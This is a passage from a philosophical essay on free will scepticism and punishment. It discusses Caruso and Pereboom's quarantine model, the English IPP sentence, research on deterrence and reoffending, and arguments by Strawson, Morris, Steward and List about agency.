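Victims and their families may feel that the state has ignored them. Caruso replies that most victims want something close to his model. He cites a 2016 American survey by the Alliance for Safety and Justice, which included more than 800 crime victims. By two to one, they preferred a system focused on rehabilitating offenders to one focused on punishing them, and six in ten preferred shorter sentences and more spending on prevention. But these answers are about policy in general, and a woman whose son was murdered might want more rehabilitation and still think two years was far too little for his killer.

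Caruso also argues that victims have no right to see an offender suffer if the suffering would be unjustified. Retributivists should agree, since they would not execute a robber just because his victim wanted it. Victims have other claims that the model can recognise because they don't require basic desert. They can ask the offender to admit what he did and help repair the damage, and they can sue him for compensation.

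### Would it deter tax evasion?

A man who lies on his tax return may be no danger to anyone's safety, so it is hard to see how locking him up would protect people. The state could make him pay what he owes. But suppose he evades £100,000 in tax and the state catches one evader in ten. If he only has to repay the money when caught, he gains £90,000 on average. To cancel that gain, the state would have to fine him another £900,000, far more than it needs to recover the tax he evaded.

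Pereboom calls any deterrence that comes as a side effect of restraining dangerous people *free general deterrence*. He now doubts that it is enough for crimes such as embezzlement and financial market manipulation, because wealthy people who are good at calculating risks may not be very afraid of losing a trading licence. He would therefore allow fines and short prison terms meant to deter other people, provided the offender can still live a reasonably good life.

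Caruso objects that this brings punishment back and uses one person to influence others. He also thinks small penalties often do more harm than Pereboom supposes. Caruso once got several speeding tickets of about $350 each and paid $250 to have the last one reduced to a parking violation. A taxi driver who couldn't afford the fine might lose his licence, keep driving because he had no other income, and end up in jail. Caruso thinks that reserving deterrent penalties for the rich would create a two-tier system of justice.

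Setting fines as a share of income would address part of this worry, but not the objection to using people. Caruso's alternatives are to make offenders compensate their victims, to supervise people better at work and to make following the rules easier than breaking them. These may help inside companies, but they would do less to stop someone cheating on a tax return at home, where Pereboom's concession seems hard to avoid. That concession also makes the model less distinctive, because the state would be harming some people mainly to deter others.

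### Smilansky's funishment

Saul Smilansky thinks that detention without desert would have to be so pleasant that we should call it *funishment*. His argument, from a 2011 paper that Pereboom and Caruso discuss, runs roughly as follows:

1. If nobody deserves hardship, criminals do not deserve the hardship of living apart from society.
2. If the state imposes an undeserved hardship on people, it must compensate them.
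3. So places of detention must be as delightful as possible, while still being secure.
4. Such places would be enormously expensive and would hardly deter anyone, so there would be more crime and more people to detain.

If offenders were detained in something like a five-star hotel, a poor man might rob a shop in the hope of being sent there. Smilansky thinks this shows that free will sceptics cannot put their view into practice.

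Pereboom and Caruso reply that if there is no basic desert, nobody can deserve compensation in that sense either. But compensation might be owed on other grounds. They also say that fairness gives a cholera patient a claim to treatment, since society benefits from her isolation, and fairness might give her a claim to compensation too. Their better reply is that detained people have a right to opportunities for a fulfilling life, a weighty right that does not require luxury. We don't put quarantined patients in five-star hotels to make up for their lost weeks, and few people think this wrongs them.

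The claim about deterrence also looks exaggerated. Most people would hate to spend ten years in even a very good hotel if they couldn't leave, see friends when they liked or go home to their children. The threat would be weakest for people who have little freedom or comfort to lose. Caruso's social policies matter to the model partly for this reason, since people with decent homes and jobs would have less to gain from detention. The cost is harder to judge, because decent detention costs more per person, but a state that stopped locking up people who pose no serious threat would have fewer people to pay for.

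### A real case of detention by risk

Courts in England and Wales could pass a sentence called *imprisonment for public protection*, or IPP, from 2005 until Parliament abolished it in 2012. Howard League's *Terminating your IPP licence* (2026), a guide from a penal reform charity, describes the rules. The judge set a minimum term, called the tariff, as punishment for the offence. After serving it, the prisoner could apply to the Parole Board for release. Anyone the board released was supervised on a licence with no fixed end and could be sent back to prison for breaking its conditions. The courts passed 8,711 of these sentences, including a version for children. Abolition did not free anyone who already had one.

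Judges used the IPP sentence for offences that were not serious enough for life imprisonment, although in practice it worked much like a life sentence. The Howard League's *Ending the detention of people on IPP sentences* (2025) reports that at the end of 2024, 99% of the prisoners who had never been released had served more than their tariff. Five with tariffs of less than six months had served at least 22 times their tariff, which for someone with a five-month tariff would mean more than nine years in prison.

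The numbers have fallen slowly. The table uses figures from Justice Inspectorates (2023), Russell Webster's summary of official statistics, and a letter by the minister Lord Timpson quoted in Beyond the Vote (2026).

| Date | Never released | Back in prison after recall | Total in prison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,269 | 1,652 | 2,921 |
| March 2025 | 1,012 | 1,532 | 2,544 |
| March 2026 | 896 | 1,433 | 2,329 |

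Most of these prisoners had therefore already left prison at least once. There were 426 recalls in 2025. The government has made it easier for people to come off their licences. According to a second letter on Beyond the Vote, this has cut the number serving the sentence in the community by more than two-thirds.

The sentence has also damaged people's health. In July 2025 The Independent reported that another 233 people were in secure hospitals after their mental health deteriorated in prison. This deterioration may prolong their detention, since a person in poor mental health will find it hard to persuade anyone that he is safe.

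Mistakes in open-ended sentences can also go unnoticed for years. *Flaw in the IPP system* (Rozenberg, 2026) describes how Niki Haycock was sentenced in 2006 to imprisonment for public protection (IPP) for offences that the IPP law did not cover. He spent nearly 18 years longer in prison than he could have expected under a correct sentence, until the Court of Appeal freed him in August 2026. A fixed sentence would have ended long before anyone noticed the error.

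Later that month the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, announced that some IPP prisoners would be among those freed under plans to ease overcrowding (Shead, 2026, *More than 800 prisoners still serving indefinite IPP sentences*). The Howard League welcomed this and said it should be "the beginning of the end of a terrible injustice". But the Morning Star's *UN urges British government to ‘eradicate the stain’ of preventative detentions* reports that United Nations experts had asked for the courts to resentence everyone who still had an IPP.

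Once prisoners' tariffs had expired, the scheme resembled the quarantine model in an important way, because it held them for what they might do rather than what they had done. But it broke most of the model's other rules. The tariff was a punishment. Many of the offences were too minor to show that nothing less than indefinite detention would protect the public. And prisoners stayed until the Parole Board decided to release them, whereas Caruso would require the state to release them unless it could prove they were dangerous.

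Caruso could therefore say that IPP does not test his model. He already complains that critics imagine governments adopting the detention without the safeguards. He compares this to the closure of mental hospitals in the United States after the 1960s, when the government failed to fund the local services meant to replace them. But Corrado can use the same example. If governments often carry out only half of a reform, it is reasonable to ask how much damage detention without the safeguards would do.

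Caruso's 20-year limit would have done little for IPP prisoners, because the first of them did not reach 20 years until 2025. Requiring the state to prove they were dangerous might have freed many of them much earlier, provided officials were willing to release people in doubtful cases. A maximum sentence tied to the offence would have freed nearly all of them without anyone predicting what they would do. A retributivist would set that maximum by desert, but a sceptic can defend one as Corrado does, because it is dangerous to let the state hold people for as long as it thinks fit. Some people would leave prison while still dangerous, and the state would have to supervise them outside.

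## Which responses to crime reduce it?

If the law sets a maximum sentence for each offence, some people will leave prison while they are still dangerous. How much this should worry us depends on how prison affects crime. A prison sentence may deter other people from crime, and while it lasts it keeps the offender from committing crimes outside prison, which criminologists call *incapacitation*. It can also make him more or less likely to offend after his release. He might learn a trade in prison, or lose the job he had and make friends with other criminals.

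### Catching people or frightening them

In the simplest economic model of deterrence, a thief weighs what he would gain against the punishment multiplied by the chance of getting it. A 1% chance of ten years in prison and a 10% chance of one year both give an expected sentence of about five weeks, so they should deter him equally. The evidence suggests that a higher chance of being caught deters more than a longer sentence. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024) ranks the likelihood of punishment as the most important factor, followed by its speed and then its severity. One reason may be that people care much less about a tenth year in prison than about being arrested tonight.

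Nagin's review *Deterrence* (2013) found that studies of police presence consistently show a deterrent effect, while lengthening already long sentences has a modest effect at most. A report by the US National Academies reached the same conclusion about long sentences. It also noted that people reoffend much less as they get older, so the last years of a long sentence probably prevent fewer crimes than the first.

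The effect of police presence on crime is hard to measure because governments send more police to places with more crime. Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky avoided this problem in a 2004 study of Buenos Aires. After terrorists bombed a Jewish centre there in 1994, the government posted police outside Jewish and Muslim institutions, for reasons unrelated to car theft. Di Tella and Schargrodsky compared 876 city blocks and found that car thefts fell by about 75% on the guarded blocks relative to the others, but hardly at all a block or two away. Some thieves may have gone elsewhere. A guard might also deter thieves by being physically in the way, whatever sentence they expect.

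Some penalty is still necessary, since the police would soon deter nobody if an arrest had no consequences. The findings on severity apply more to raising a sentence from 20 years to 25 than to replacing a fine with a week in prison. Durlauf and Nagin suggest that governments could reduce crime at no extra cost by shortening sentences and spending the savings on police, but they call this conclusion tentative. The drunk driver, who ignored two warnings, presumably expected to get home unnoticed, so a good chance of being breath-tested would probably have been a stronger deterrent than a longer maximum sentence.

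### Comparing people who went to prison with people who didn't

*Custodial Sanctions and Reoffending* (Petrich, Pratt and colleagues, 2021) combined 981 estimates from 116 studies, most of them American. On average, people sentenced to custody reoffended more than people given sentences such as probation. The difference was about 8 percentage points, equivalent to reoffending rates of 54% and 46%.

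But judges tend to imprison people who were already more likely to reoffend, and nearly half the estimates did not adjust for this. When Petrich and colleagues looked only at natural experiments, in which something close to chance decided who went to prison, the average difference in reoffending was about zero. This is still evidence against the view that prison teaches people not to reoffend, though an average could hide benefits to some people and harm to others.

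Many of these natural experiments use courts that assign cases to judges at random. Some judges are stricter than others, so similar defendants get different sentences by luck. If those who get strict judges reoffend less, prison is probably the reason. The method applies only to borderline defendants, not to murderers, whom every judge would imprison, or to people whom no judge would imprison.

### The Norwegian study

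*Incarceration, Recidivism, and Employment* (Bhuller, Dahl and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to 33,548 cases decided by 500 Norwegian judges between 2005 and 2009. A judge near the strict end of the range sent about 54% of defendants to prison, compared with about 37% for one near the lenient end.

Defendants whose judge was 10 points stricter were about 4.5 percentage points more likely to go to prison and 1.3 percentage points less likely to face a new charge within five years. If the extra prison sentences caused that whole fall, they cut the chance of a new charge by 1.3 divided by 4.5, or about 29 percentage points, among people imprisoned only because their judge was stricter. Without prison, about 73% of these borderline defendants would have faced a new charge.

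Incapacitation cannot explain most of this reduction. Prisoners served about six months on average, and almost all of them were out within two years of the court's decision. Over the following three years they were still about 25 percentage points less likely to face a charge. A simple comparison of the same defendants would have suggested that prison increases reoffending, because those who went to prison were 11 percentage points more likely to reoffend than those who did not.

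The improvement came from people who had not been working beforehand. Prison raised their chance of joining a job training programme by 35 percentage points and their chance of finding work within five years by 36, and it cut their chance of reoffending by 43. For people who already had jobs, prison had no significant effect on crime, but it made them 29 percentage points less likely to work afterwards, almost entirely because they did not go back to their old employers.

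The overall estimate is imprecise, and the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 50 points. The study also doesn't prove that training caused the reduction. Defendants were randomly assigned to judges but not to training programmes, and prison may have frightened some people as well as teaching them skills. Still, the people who stopped offending seem to have been those who trained and found work, which is hard to explain by fear alone.

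### Why American results differ

A third of the places in Norway's prisons are in open prisons that look more like dormitories than cell blocks. Prisoners have their own cells, usually near home, and get help finding work and housing when they leave. Most Norwegian employers do not ask about criminal records. Bhuller and colleagues report that Norway spent about $118,000 a year on each prisoner, compared with an average of $31,000 in the United States. But Americans spent longer in prison, 2.9 years on average, so a typical American sentence cost about $90,000 and a Norwegian one about $60,000.

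These differences probably matter, but they are not the whole explanation. Sweden also emphasises rehabilitation, yet a similar study there found that prison had little effect on crime after six years. Results also conflict between two large American studies, *Heterogeneous Impacts of Sentencing Decisions* (Jordan, Karger and Neal, 2023) and *Conviction, Incarceration, and Recidivism* (Humphries, Ouss and colleagues, 2025).

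| Defendants | Cases | Alternative to prison | Effect of prison on new charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 33,548 | Any other outcome | 29 points lower over five years |
| Chicago, first offenders | 70,581 in both Chicago groups | Any other outcome | 23 points lower over seven years |
| Chicago, repeat offenders | As above | Any other outcome | Lower for about three years, then no difference |
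| Virginia | 183,381 | Conviction without custody | Lower in the first year only |

The Chicago result for first offenders is surprising because Illinois prisons are not considered a model of rehabilitation. Jordan and colleagues think other American studies missed the effect because they analysed all defendants together. Judges who were strict with first offenders were often lenient with repeat offenders, and when Jordan and colleagues ignored this, the lasting benefit disappeared from their own results. However, their sample included only men. Among first offenders, case details also predicted the judge's strictness slightly better than they would have if cases had been assigned purely by chance. Other versions of the analysis still gave reductions of 19 to 28 points.

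In Virginia, Humphries and colleagues also compared people whom judges convicted but did not lock up with people whose cases were dismissed. Conviction raised the chance of a new felony charge over seven years by 24 percentage points, with a range of uncertainty from 5 to 43 points. A criminal record may have made it harder to find honest work, or prosecutors may have been readier to charge someone who had one. One of the assumptions behind the estimate failed a test, although a second method gave similar results. If the finding is right, it may also help to explain Norway's success, since an American who learns a trade in prison may still find that nobody will hire him because of his record.

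Prison could help some first offenders even though leniency helps others. Conversable Economist's *Does Leniency for First Offenders Pay Off* (2026) describes research by the economist Jennifer Doleac, who finds that leniency works well for people facing a first, nonviolent misdemeanour charge. These people were never likely to go to prison, so a court might do well both to drop a minor charge and spare someone a record, and to imprison a man whom it is going to convict of a felony anyway.

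When Norway began letting some offenders serve their sentences at home with an electronic tag instead of in prison, reoffending within two years fell by about 15%, according to *Better out than in*. An earlier version of that study, Andersen and Telle's *Electronic monitoring and recidivism*, found the strongest effects among people with no previous imprisonment or recent unemployment. This fits the result from Norway's prisons, because a tag lets people keep their jobs. Andersen and Telle warn that reoffending was already unstable before tagging began, and that courts may have started giving more people the sentences that qualified for tagging. By 2026, 40% of unconditional prison sentences in Norway were served entirely on a tag, according to *When Punishment Begins at Home* (2026).

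*The impacts of incarceration on crime* (Roodman, 2017) estimates that imprisoning somewhat fewer people across the United States as a whole would make no difference to crime outside prison. Roodman rightly calls this estimate uncertain, having obtained the data behind eight of the studies and found serious problems in seven.

### Programmes that try to change people

Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso want to reform offenders with methods that appeal to reason. The best-known of these methods are *cognitive behavioural programmes*, which teach people to notice the thoughts that get them into trouble and to respond differently. In one exercise, a boy has thirty seconds to get a ball from his partner. Most boys try to take it by force, and the leader asks afterwards why nobody asked for it.

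That exercise comes from Becoming a Man, a programme for teenagers in poor parts of Chicago. Sara Heller and colleagues reported two randomised trials of it in 2017. While the programme ran, it reduced participants' total arrests by 28 to 35% and arrests for violent crimes by 45 to 50%. In the first trial, though, the effect on arrests faded after the programme ended.

Results in prisons are less encouraging. Gabrielle Beaudry and colleagues combined 29 randomised trials of psychological treatment in prison, with 9,443 participants, in a 2021 review for *The Lancet Psychiatry*. Treatment appeared to cut the odds of reoffending by 28%. Without the smallest trials, the reduction was 13%, which could easily have been due to chance. Small trials with disappointing results often go unpublished, so the lower figure is probably nearer the truth. Petrich and colleagues cite a much larger average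 effect, of about 26 points, for treatment that follows the best principles, but large randomised trials have not reliably found an effect close to that size.

Some programmes may even do harm. In 2017 Britain's Ministry of Justice published a study of its main prison course for sex offenders, which prisons had run for two decades in the belief that it worked. The study compared 2,562 men who had taken the course with 13,219 similar men who had not. Over about eight years, 10% of the treated men and 8% of the others committed another sexual offence. The men were not randomly assigned to the course, so the treated men may have been more dangerous to begin with, in ways the records did not show.

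Practical help has a mixed record too. Bhuller and colleagues note that American trials of training for people leaving prison found small effects or none. Humphries and colleagues say the same of large trials of probation and parole conditions.

*Restorative justice* usually brings an offender together with the victim to discuss the harm and agree how to repair it. This is close to the protest and reconciliation that Pereboom recommends. In 2013 Heather Strang and colleagues reviewed ten randomised trials of such meetings, with about 1,900 offenders, and found a modest reduction in reoffending over two years. Everyone in these trials was willing to take part, so the result may not extend to reluctant offenders.

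A later trial in San Francisco, by Yotam Shem-Tov and colleagues, randomly offered a restorative programme to some of 143 teenagers facing felony charges. Those who received the offer were 19 percentage points less likely to be arrested within six months than those who did not. But teenagers who completed the programme also avoided prosecution. If a conviction is as harmful as it seems to be in Virginia, avoiding one may have helped them more than the meeting did.

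An Australian trial is closer to the case of the drunk driver. In the late 1990s, researchers in Canberra randomly sent 900 drink-drivers either to court or to a restorative conference. Those who went to a conference committed slightly more offences afterwards, about six more a year for every 100 drivers. This may be because only courts could take away their licences. Most of these drivers had hurt nobody, so they had no victim to meet. The driver in our example might respond better to meeting the cyclist he injured, but it would be unwise to let him keep his licence for that reason.

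### What a retributivist can accept

None of these findings depends on whether anyone has free will. A person who believes in basic desert can conclude from the same studies that 25-year sentences waste money. Negative retributivists can accept nearly everything here, since they treat desert only as an upper limit on punishment and can choose whatever works best within it. Even someone who thinks wrongdoers *ought* to suffer can support more police and shorter sentences. They can also support decent, uncrowded prisons, because losing one's liberty is already a punishment.

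Retributivists face a harder choice if a deserved punishment causes more crime. Suppose that convicting a guilty man makes him 24 points more likely to face another felony charge, as in Virginia. A retributivist can say that justice requires the conviction anyway, but the people he goes on to rob will have done nothing to deserve it. (Dropping such cases routinely might weaken deterrence, and if Paul Robinson and John Darley are right, it might also cost the law some public respect. The Virginia study did not measure either effect.)

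Choosing sentences by their outcomes can also mean treating people differently for the same crime. Suppose two Norwegians, one employed and one unemployed, commit the same burglary. The study suggests that prison would make the unemployed man much less likely to reoffend, but that the employed man would only lose his job. A judge who cared only about results would therefore have a reason to imprison the unemployed man and let the other go home. A retributivist would find this plainly unfair, because both men did the same thing.

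A sceptic can object to it as well, since the state should do no more harm than protection requires and might be able to train the unemployed man without locking him up. It is unclear whether this would work. Hardly any of the unemployed Norwegians whose sentences depended on which judge they got would have joined a training programme if they had stayed out of prison, and training after prison has had disappointing results in America. The judge studies compare prison only with the alternatives that courts already had, so we cannot learn from them how well a better alternative would have worked.

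## Would people still be agents, or only mechanisms to be adjusted?

A judge who chooses a sentence purely for its results asks, much like a mechanic, what would make the offender work properly. In *Let's all stop beating Basil's car*, the biologist Richard Dawkins (2006) says he thinks judges should take this approach. He uses an example from the television comedy *Fawlty Towers*, in which Basil Fawlty's car won't start. Basil warns the car, counts to three, gives it one more chance and then thrashes it with a branch. We laugh because a sensible person would check whether it had run out of petrol. Dawkins asks why we don't also laugh at a judge who punishes a murderer, since the laws of physics govern brains as surely as they govern machines. He thinks we should regard murderers and vandals as "faulty units that need fixing or replacing", though he doubts that he will ever manage it himself.

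If sceptics are right about basic desert, a murderer no more deserves to suffer than the car does. But the joke is not evidence for this, because the car, unlike a murderer, feels no pain, had no reason for what it did and cannot understand a warning. Any one of these differences would make beating it absurd, whether or not determinism is true.

The most important difference between the drunk driver and Basil's car is that the driver understood his two warnings. Basil's shout of "I warned you" is funny because a car can't understand a warning. Even someone who cares only about results has to handle the driver differently, by telling him things, asking him questions and arguing with him. Dawkins treats his readers this way when he gives them reasons to change their minds about punishment.

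### Strawson on excuses and exemptions

P. F. Strawson tried to explain why we do not treat one another like cars, and why determinism gives us no reason to start. He begins with the pleas that lead us to stop resenting someone. Some, which philosophers now call *excuses*, change how we see the injury, such as "He didn't know", "Someone pushed him" or "It was the only way". Others, now called *exemptions*, change how we see the person, such as "He's only a child" or "He's deluded". When we accept an exemption, we tend to take the objective attitude towards the person. We may pity him, fear him or even love him in some ways, but Strawson says we can only pretend to quarrel or reason with him.

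His argument about determinism then goes roughly like this:

1. We have reason to stop resenting people only if they have an excuse or an exemption.
2. Determinism does not give everyone an excuse, because it does not imply that people who hurt others never know what they are doing.
3. Determinism does not exempt everyone either, because exemptions are for abnormal people, and abnormality cannot be universal.
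4. So determinism gives us no reason to stop resenting people in general.

Strawson supports this with the way we treat children. We hold a girl a little more responsible at ten than at five, and more again at fifteen. He says it would be grotesque to think that she was gradually escaping determinism as she grew up. So we don't decide how to treat her by judging how free she is from causes.

The third step has an obvious weakness. Paul Russell, in *Free Will and Moral Sentiments*, points out that Strawson conflates being abnormal with lacking an ability. If a disease blinded everyone, blindness would be normal, but nobody could see. Sceptics say that everyone lacks the control that desert requires, so saying that most people are normal does not answer them.

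The first step of Strawson's argument is weaker. *Taking the Straight Path* (De Mesel, 2022) describes a 1995 exchange between Strawson and the philosopher Rajendra Prasad. Prasad objected that determinism might itself be a reason to stop resenting people, even if none of the usual pleas applied. Strawson could rule this out only by assuming that only the usual pleas count, which is what he was trying to prove. He replied that his argument was indeed "either invalid or question-begging".

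In the same reply, Strawson said that to act freely, a person must be under no overwhelming compulsion and have the resources and opportunity to do something else. Ideally, he must also know what he is doing, be aware of other possibilities and choose in the light of his own beliefs and values. Strawson found nothing here that determinism contradicts, and said he was content if this made him a mere compatibilist. But Derk Pereboom's Professor Plum, in the version with a normal upbringing, seems to meet all these conditions. Strawson's later position therefore needs an answer to Pereboom's argument, although his original essay had seemed to make one unnecessary.

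### Could we give up resentment, and would we be poorer?

Strawson also claims that a complete and lasting objective attitude is "practically inconceivable" for us. He compares our commitment to ordinary relationships with our habit of expecting the future to resemble the past, which no philosophical argument could make us give up.

Russell replies that being prone to an emotion is different from being justified in feeling it on a particular occasion. A jealous man may never stop being prone to jealousy, but he can learn that each of his suspicions is unfounded. Similarly, if we discovered that hidden manipulators had been controlling everybody for years, we would still be prone to resentment, but we might decide that it was unjustified every time.

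Sommers (2007), in *The Objective Attitude*, compares losing a belief in moral responsibility to losing religious faith. Joshua grows up as an Orthodox Jew in Brooklyn, certain that God exists. He befriends an atheist, and they agree to exchange and discuss books. The first book impresses him but does not change his belief. Some years later he notices that his certainty has faded without his having decided anything. He eventually stops believing, although he still feels guilty when he does not fast on Yom Kippur. Sommers, whose father went through something similar, thinks a belief in moral responsibility can fade in the same gradual way. He does not expect many people to lose it completely, so his view is closer to Strawson's than it first appears. Strawson denied that we could see everyone objectively all the time, and Joshua's story suggests only that we could do it much more often.

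Even if we could never stop resenting people, this would not show that our resentment was justified. Richard Holton's lecture notes, *Free Will X*, make this point through an analogy with religion. If humans naturally believed in a god and flourished when they did, we would still want to know whether that god existed. Strawson would say that we can justify particular attitudes from within ordinary human life, but that asking us to justify the whole framework of attitudes makes no sense. This reply works better for attachment to other people than for the belief that someone deserves to suffer, since many people have come to doubt that belief while remaining deeply attached to others.

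Strawson says that if we could choose whether to keep these attitudes, it would be rational to decide by what human life would gain or lose, not by whether determinism is true. To show what would be lost, Susan Wolf imagines a world where everyone takes the objective attitude and people choose friends as they now choose clothes or furniture, for the right mixture of pleasure and practicality.

Sommers answers that people would still choose friends the way they do now. Someone can believe that a woman cannot deserve praise without believing that she is like a sofa. He accepts the term "objective attitude" for his own view, but means only that we see people as natural beings who cannot deserve praise or blame. Strawson's objective attitude also involves giving up on reasoning with them, and Sommers fairly says that Strawson gives little argument for connecting the two. A mathematician can persuade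 a colleague that her proof contains a mistake without either of them thinking that she deserves to suffer for it. Pereboom says for similar reasons that sceptics need not take the objective attitude at all. Some emotions might have to change, but the cyclist could still protest to the drunk driver.

### A right to be punished

In *Persons and Punishment* (1968), Herbert Morris develops C. S. Lewis's complaint about compulsory cures. *The right to punishment*, a set of Pomona College class notes, lists his four claims: wrongdoers have a right to be punished; this right comes from the right to be treated as a person; the right to be treated as a person is absolute, and nobody can give it up; and denying it means denying people every other right.

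Morris compares two ways of controlling harmful behaviour. In a system of punishment, rules benefit everybody as long as people restrain themselves. A thief takes the benefits without accepting the restraint, and punishment cancels his unfair advantage. He knew the rule, so what happens to him depends on his own choice. In a system of therapy, stealing is treated as a symptom, something that happened to him, like flu, and therapists decide what to do about it.

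A drunk driver might rather spend six months in prison than hear that his decision was a symptom. He might say that he isn't ill and took the car because he wanted to get home. It is easy to sympathise with him, but he is asking people to take his reasons seriously, and they could do this without making him suffer. Calling punishment his right is also odd, because people can usually waive their rights, and a convicted man can't waive his sentence. Rights also usually protect a person's interests, and most prisoners would say that prison is against theirs. *Right to Be Punished?*, a journal article, argues that neither the theory that bases rights on a person's will nor the one that bases them on interests supports a right to be punished.

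Morris's claim that all other rights would disappear is the most alarming of the four. In *Justice without Moral Responsibility?*, Shaw (2019) answers this sort of worry by arguing that people can have rights without being responsible for what they do. The argument uses a variation on the scapegoat case. To prevent a riot, the authorities blame an attack on Timothy, a gentle man with severe learning disabilities, and lock him in a secure hospital. Nobody claims that he deserves this, since neither he nor the real attacker, who has similar disabilities, is a responsible agent. Yet the authorities have plainly wronged him by lying about his character and using him to calm a mob.

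This answers Morris's most extreme claim, but he still has a good point about respect. The driver can understand a rule and explain himself, so officials who treated him exactly as they should treat Timothy would ignore those abilities. Sceptics can agree, because they never denied that he has them. Morris's objection applies to anyone who thinks all crime is illness, and to Dawkins's talk of faulty units, but much less to a sceptic who would give the driver fair warning, a hearing and a say in his treatment.

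### Three claims that sound alike

Much of the fear that determinism would turn people into mechanisms comes from confusing three claims. The drunk driver shows how different they are.

| Claim | What it implies about the drunk driver |
|---|---|
| Actions have causes | His character, the alcohol and his thinking led him to drive |
| Deliberation makes no difference | He would have driven whatever he had thought about it |
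| There are no agents | Nobody decided to drive; various events in a body led to a car moving |

Dawkins begins with the laws of physics and the causes of behaviour, and within a few paragraphs he calls intentional agents a "useful fiction". That step needs an argument, because something can be caused and still be real, as a storm is.

A simple computer program shows why causes do not make deliberation useless. To find the largest number in the list 3, 8, 5, 12, 7, the program stores the first number, then compares the stored number with each later one and keeps the larger. The program is deterministic, so given this list it was always going to return 12. But it returns 12 only because it makes the comparisons, and without them it would return 3, the number it stored first.

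The program has to treat every number as a possible answer until it reaches the end. The driver standing by his car is in a similar position. Even if the outcome is fixed, he doesn't know what it is, and he has to compare driving home with taking a taxi to find out what he will do. If he stops thinking because his choice is "already determined", that will help cause what happens next, probably for the worse.

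The program in this example compares numbers but has no preference about the result, so few people would say that it decides anything. The example shows that a fixed outcome can depend on a process of comparison, but it doesn't show that a determined person would be an agent.

### What people think determinism means

Most people who read about a universe where earlier events completely cause everything say that nobody there could be morally responsible. Some philosophers take this as evidence that incompatibilism is common sense. In *Explaining Away Incompatibilist Intuitions*, Murray and Nahmias (2012) suspected that many of these people thought determinism involved *bypassing*, meaning that people end up doing what they do regardless of what they think, want or try. Bypassing would rule out responsibility, but determinism does not imply bypassing, so surveys about determinism may be misleading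 if people confuse the two.

Rose and Nichols, in *The Lesson of Bypassing*, describe how Murray and Nahmias tested this. Participants read one of two descriptions of a deterministic universe. In one, earlier events completely cause John's decision to have French fries. In the other, the universe starts again and again from the same conditions, and everyone makes the same decisions each time. Participants then rated statements on a six-point scale, including "what a person wants has no effect on what they end up doing". Those who agreed with statements like this were much less likely to think that people in that universe could be free or responsible. Murray and Nahmias concluded that the mistake about bypassing largely explained why answers about responsibility differed between the two descriptions.

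But people might instead first feel that nobody in a deterministic universe is free, and then infer that the wants of people there have no effect. One answer can predict another without causing it. In Rose and Nichols's own study, everyone read the same description and then answered questions about either a deterministic universe or one where human decisions were not determined. A statistical search for the best-fitting causal order favoured their explanation over Murray and Nahmias's. The study had only 60 participants, so it is better evidence that the question is open than that Rose and Nichols are right.

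People make this apparent mistake about human self-control but not about computers. Knobe (2025) reports in *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?* that people think a computer's output would still depend on its data and code in a deterministic universe. They also think a person in that universe could crave ice cream and give in, but could not crave it and resist. Knobe concludes that they have understood the story and think human self-control, unlike computing, requires freedom from causes. The psychologist Sam Murray replied that many people have no real concept of determinism. In one of his studies, a fair number of participants agreed both that someone would do a certain thing no matter what and that there was a slight chance he would choose not to.

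People's answers depend heavily on how determinism is worded. According to *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will*, about four in five people said that free will and responsibility could survive even if a brain scanner could predict everything a person would decide. These answers can't show whether determinism is compatible with free will, but they do show that "your actions are determined" is a risky way to explain scepticism, since many people will take it to mean that their choices have no effect.

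### Agency without desert

Sceptics such as Pereboom can therefore keep agency while rejecting basic desert, and Sommers adds that they need not deny that we plan our lives or reflect on our own desires. Some sceptics talk as if they did deny it, however. Sommers imagines a sceptic called Sally, who thinks a burglar could have refrained from robbing her house only in the way a tree could have refrained from falling on it. Sally is wrong to treat the two as so alike, because a burglar, unlike a tree, can change his plans. A light in the window or a conversation with his brother the night before might have made him think again.

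Helen Steward, in *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), argues that sceptics who accept determinism can't keep agency so easily. She thinks determinism would rule out action itself, including the actions of many animals. In outline:

1. When an agent acts, she settles there and then whether and how her body will move.
2. If determinism is true, the distant past and the laws of nature have already settled every movement.
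3. Nobody can settle what is already settled.
4. So if determinism is true, nobody ever acts.

Steward takes it as obvious that people and many animals act, and concludes that determinism is false. Her argument is a serious challenge because it can start from an action as simple as a cat jumping onto a wall, rather than from blame or desert. If she is right, a driver who responds to reasons but whose behaviour is determined is not an agent at all, however complicated the events inside him are.

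Much depends on what "settle" means. Suppose a committee is split four to four and the chair votes for a new cycle lane. She has settled the matter in the ordinary sense, even if everyone who knew her could have predicted her vote. A compatibilist will say that action requires only this kind of settling. Steward also requires that, when the chair acts, it is still open whether she will do so. Otherwise, on Steward's view, her vote is just a stage in a process that was under way before she was born.

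Our ordinary idea of action may not require an open future. If physicists proved that a deterministic interpretation of quantum mechanics was correct, we would be more likely to conclude that jumping doesn't require an open future than that no cat had ever jumped onto a wall.

Openness also brings back the problem of luck. Steward's reply makes the luck less extreme but does not remove it. She thinks a sensible person need only have been able to refrain from acting when and as he did, not to do something crazy instead. The drunk driver, for example, could have left the keys in his pocket for another minute.

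### Two ways to defend agency

Christian List argues that an agent's future can be open even if physics is deterministic. In *Why Free Will Is Real* (2019), he says free will requires an agent to have intentions and goals, more than one possible course of action, and mental states that control what the agent does. He thinks we should look for all three in psychology rather than in physics.

Suppose that, say, 1,000 different arrangements of particles would all count as the drunk driver standing by his car with the same thoughts, desires and memories. Each arrangement has only one physically possible future. He drives in 700 of them and calls a taxi in 300. If we describe him only in psychological terms, either could happen next, so on List's view he really can do either.

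A critic will object that the driver is in only one of these 1,000 arrangements, so the second possibility merely reflects our ignorance. List replies that our best explanations of what people do refer to beliefs and intentions, and that we have no better guide to what is real than such explanations. On his view, asking about the driver's particles changes the subject from what an agent can do to what a collection of particles can do. This is a reasonable defence of agency, and it also explains why mental states are not bypassed. If the driver had intended to take a taxi, he would have taken one, whereas a slightly different arrangement of particles with the same intention would usually have made no difference. The defence helps less with desert, because whether he was in one of the 700 arrangements or one of the 300 depended on details he could neither know about nor control, which sceptics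 will call luck.

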